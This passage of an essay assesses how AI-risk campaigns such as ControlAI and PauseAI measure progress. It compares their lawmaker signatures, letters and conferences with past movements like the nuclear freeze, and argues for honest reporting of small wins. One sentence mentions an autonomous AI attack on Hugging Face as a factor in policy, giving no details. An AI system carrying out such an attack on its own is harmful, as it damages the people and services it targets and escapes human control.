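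The House victory is the clearest case of a goal shrinking. Amendments had weakened the resolution, which was non-binding, and later the same month the House voted to fund the new MX missile. A member could therefore please both sides. The campaign had become very good at winning votes that carried little political risk, but had much less idea how to win riskier ones. In 1984 the Democrat Walter Mondale endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan. Local groups dwindled, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace organisation.

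The freeze never happened, but in 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which went further than a freeze for those weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for pushing Reagan into negotiations. David Meyer, in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), puts more weight on how politicians took over the issue and dropped the movement's original demands. They may both be right, since politicians would have had no reason to take over a movement they could ignore. Gorbachev probably mattered more than either. A volunteer who quit in 1984 because the campaign had achieved nothing had good reason to think so then, but the 1987 agreement weakened that case.

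### Despair while support is growing

Bill Moyer thought this kind of despair was a normal stage in a successful movement. His theory divides such a movement into eight stages. After years of quiet preparation, a trigger event leads to a "take-off", with large protests and constant news coverage. In the fifth stage, many activists decide they have failed, because the government hasn't changed its policy, the crowds are smaller and reporters have lost interest. Yet in the sixth stage, which overlaps with the fifth, a majority of the public comes to agree with the movement.

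Moyer had seen this among opponents of the Seabrook nuclear power station in New Hampshire. In 1977 police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied the site, and nuclear power became a national issue. Moyer met some of the organisers early the next year and expected them to be proud, but they were dejected because construction was continuing. American utilities soon stopped ordering new reactors, and Seabrook's owners abandoned one of the two they had planned, though the other opened in 1990. High costs and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had a lot to do with these decisions.

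There is reason to be suspicious of the theory, both because it is comforting and because Moyer drew his stages mainly from movements that won. Activists in a movement that really is failing also see smaller crowds and an unmoved government. To tell whether it is failing, a campaign has to look at evidence that doesn't depend on its members' mood. Smaller marches may not matter much if support in polls is rising, new kinds of organisation are joining and opponents have started to offer concessions. If these signs are weakening too, the despair is probably justified.

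The AI campaigns are probably closer to Moyer's take-off stage than to his fifth, since their largest marches and rush of sign-ups both came in the autumn of 2026. If so, this would be a good time to warn new members that attendance will probably fall eventually. People who expect a lull are less likely to see it as proof that they wasted their time.

### ControlAI's supporters in parliament

ControlAI has the most impressive numbers of any AI campaign. Since late 2024 its staff have briefed British lawmakers individually and asked them to sign a public statement. Early on, 31 of the 70 lawmakers they had met had agreed to sign, according to Ben and Severin's survey of AI campaigns. The number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. The most detailed assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary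 outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 by 5 May 2026. In August the campaign's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still listed "over 125".

Ben and Severin describe the early supporters as standing against the development of superintelligence, which is stronger than the statement those supporters signed. In it, they said that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but not for a ban. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the other 93 are at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. That makes roughly 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

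The campaign says that its meetings produced this support. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that about half of the lawmakers the campaign briefs go on to support it, many of whom had never heard of the risk. The claim is fairly convincing, because someone who signs a statement shortly after first hearing about its subject was probably persuaded by the meeting. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staffers and MPs had also told the campaign that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". But lawmakers choose whether to accept a meeting, so the half who signed came from an unusually interested group, and we can't expect half of the remaining MPs to sign.

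García Martínez, who led the briefings, mentions two outside causes. Sexualised deepfakes had made harm from AI politically urgent, and lawmakers could see the technology advancing. She also reports that support grew faster after the first 40 to 50 signatures, because supporters introduced colleagues and others felt safer joining. The published counts show this faster growth in 2025 but not in 2026.

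| Period | Approximate new supporters per month |
|---|---|
| December 2024 to spring 2025 | 6 |
| Spring to December 2025 | 10 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 5 |
| May to August 2026 | Few or none reported |

The slowdown may only mean that the easiest supporters had already signed, or that the website was out of date. The campaign had also moved to a harder request. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that in September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on building superintelligence in Britain and to seek an international agreement. Adding the two lists together would count many people twice.

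The assessment by lgonza compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others and ranks it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, won 246 parliamentary supporters in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, while ControlAI was gaining more than 90 a year. Both authors disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. ControlAI compares less well with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion. Signing a motion is easy for an MP, but the campaign also achieved its goal when Britain passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the launch.

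ControlAI's supporters have so far produced debates and proposals. Andrea credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords. One peer who called for a ban in January 2026 had been interested in the subject since reading a book called *The Silicon Idol* in their youth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The campaign can hardly have created that concern, but it may have given the peer an occasion to express it. In March a supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, tabled an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency.

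Sobel then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September. The campaign's role here is clear because it drafted the bill, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains. Such bills very rarely become law, and the government declined to support this one, but it left room for narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. If such a measure passes, ControlAI will have a good claim to some of the credit, but the autonomous attack on Hugging Face and the officials who were already worried will probably have contributed too.

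Although backbenchers can embarrass a government, ministers decide what it does, so the hardest part is still ahead. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its allies over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

In 2025 PauseAI UK organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. Sixty policymakers signed it. TIME's report on the letter established that the company hadn't given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later the institute received early access to the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

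Da Rui and Fournes call this notable but rightly stop short of saying that the letter caused it. The letter may have made a second failure embarrassing for Google, particularly because some signatories could question the company in parliament. But Google had already faced criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro, rival companies were giving the institute access, and Google may have had more time before a more important launch. With only one model before the letter and one after it, the timing is weak evidence that the letter had an effect.

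To illustrate with invented numbers how much credit the letter might deserve, suppose Google had a 50% chance of giving access without it and a 60% chance with it. Now that Google has given access, the chance that the letter caused it is 10 in 60, or one in six. That would still be a good result for one letter, but it falls far short of supporting the claim "we made Google open its models to inspectors".

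The win was also modest because the government can learn about a danger from testing before release, but the company isn't obliged to act on it, and a dangerous model may do harm inside the company before anyone releases it. Early access is a small win in Weick's sense only if somebody uses it to ask for the power to stop a release.

### The European Parliament conference

PauseAI's claim about its February 2026 conference in Brussels is the weakest of the three. The event was an achievement for a volunteer movement. Ondřej Kolář, an MEP, co-hosted it, and the AI scientist Stuart Russell gave the main speech. Eight MEPs attended, about 1% of the European Parliament.

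Da Rui and Fournes say the conference "led" Brando Benifei to suggest extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI so that developers would face restrictions once their systems passed certain levels of capability. Benifei's opinion carries weight because he was one of the two MEPs who steered the AI Act through parliament. But he had also spent years in that role thinking about how to regulate these systems, and might have made the suggestion at any event on the subject. The suggestion is also several steps away from becoming a rule. The conference probably gave him a reason to make it in public that day, and PauseAI could find out more by asking him.

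### Stopping a data centre

Local campaigns against data centres have won more than any campaign on catastrophic risk. In August 2025, after residents packed public meetings over water and electricity, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against bringing a huge proposed data centre called Project Blue into the city. The cause was easy to see, because the council had been negotiating with the developer and the obvious change was the residents' opposition.

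The developer then pursued the project outside the city, with a redesign that would use much less water. This was still a partial victory for people worried about Tucson's water, but it didn't help with concerns about superintelligence, since the computers would be just as powerful. Local opposition could slow AI development if it blocked sites faster than companies could find new ones. Blocked and delayed American projects were worth about $156 billion in 2025, which is enough to take the possibility seriously, but a delayed project may open only a few months late and a blocked one may move to another state or country.

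Tucson is good evidence that organised residents can beat a wealthy technology company. A campaign for a treaty can fairly use it to answer someone who thinks such companies always win, but listing it as progress on extinction risk would be misleading.

### Reporting progress to someone who doubts it

Koo and Fishbach's result suggests that a campaign should begin with the progress made for some readers and the work remaining for others. Every reader should get both, because either alone would mislead.

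| Reader | Begin with | Then add |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the campaign can't win | "Advisers said nobody would sign a statement mentioning extinction. 125 lawmakers have." | The government still opposes a ban |
| Thinks the campaign doesn't need them | "About 600 of the 650 MPs haven't signed, and yours is one of them." | A date when constituents are meeting that MP |
| Thinks the matter is settled | "The institute can test a model before release. It can't stop the release." | What a law would have to change |

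No experiment has tested how people who accept AI risk arguments respond to messages that report a win and say how small it was. The best reason to mention the size is Hagmann and colleagues' finding that people kept supporting a small measure after learning how small it was. A campaign may therefore be able to say that a win was minor without losing support for it.

An organisation should choose its measure of progress in advance and keep reporting it. If it counts signatures while they are rising, then switches to debates, then to newspaper coverage, it can report progress every month for years without getting closer to its goal. ControlAI had a good reason to move from a general statement to a letter about a ban, but its supporters would learn more if it published the signature counts for both each quarter, along with the number of lawmakers who refused to sign.

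When a campaign reports honestly which actions produced its wins, volunteers can also work out what to do next. ControlAI tells visitors to its home page that lawmakers support the campaign partly because they "have received thousands of messages from people like you". By lgonza's estimate, more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers directly produced between five and ten of the 125 signatures, or at best one for every thousand emails. Meetings produced about one signature for every two held, though the emails may have helped staff to get some of those meetings. After seeing only the home page, a volunteer will send another email, but with both figures they will probably ask their MP for an appointment instead.
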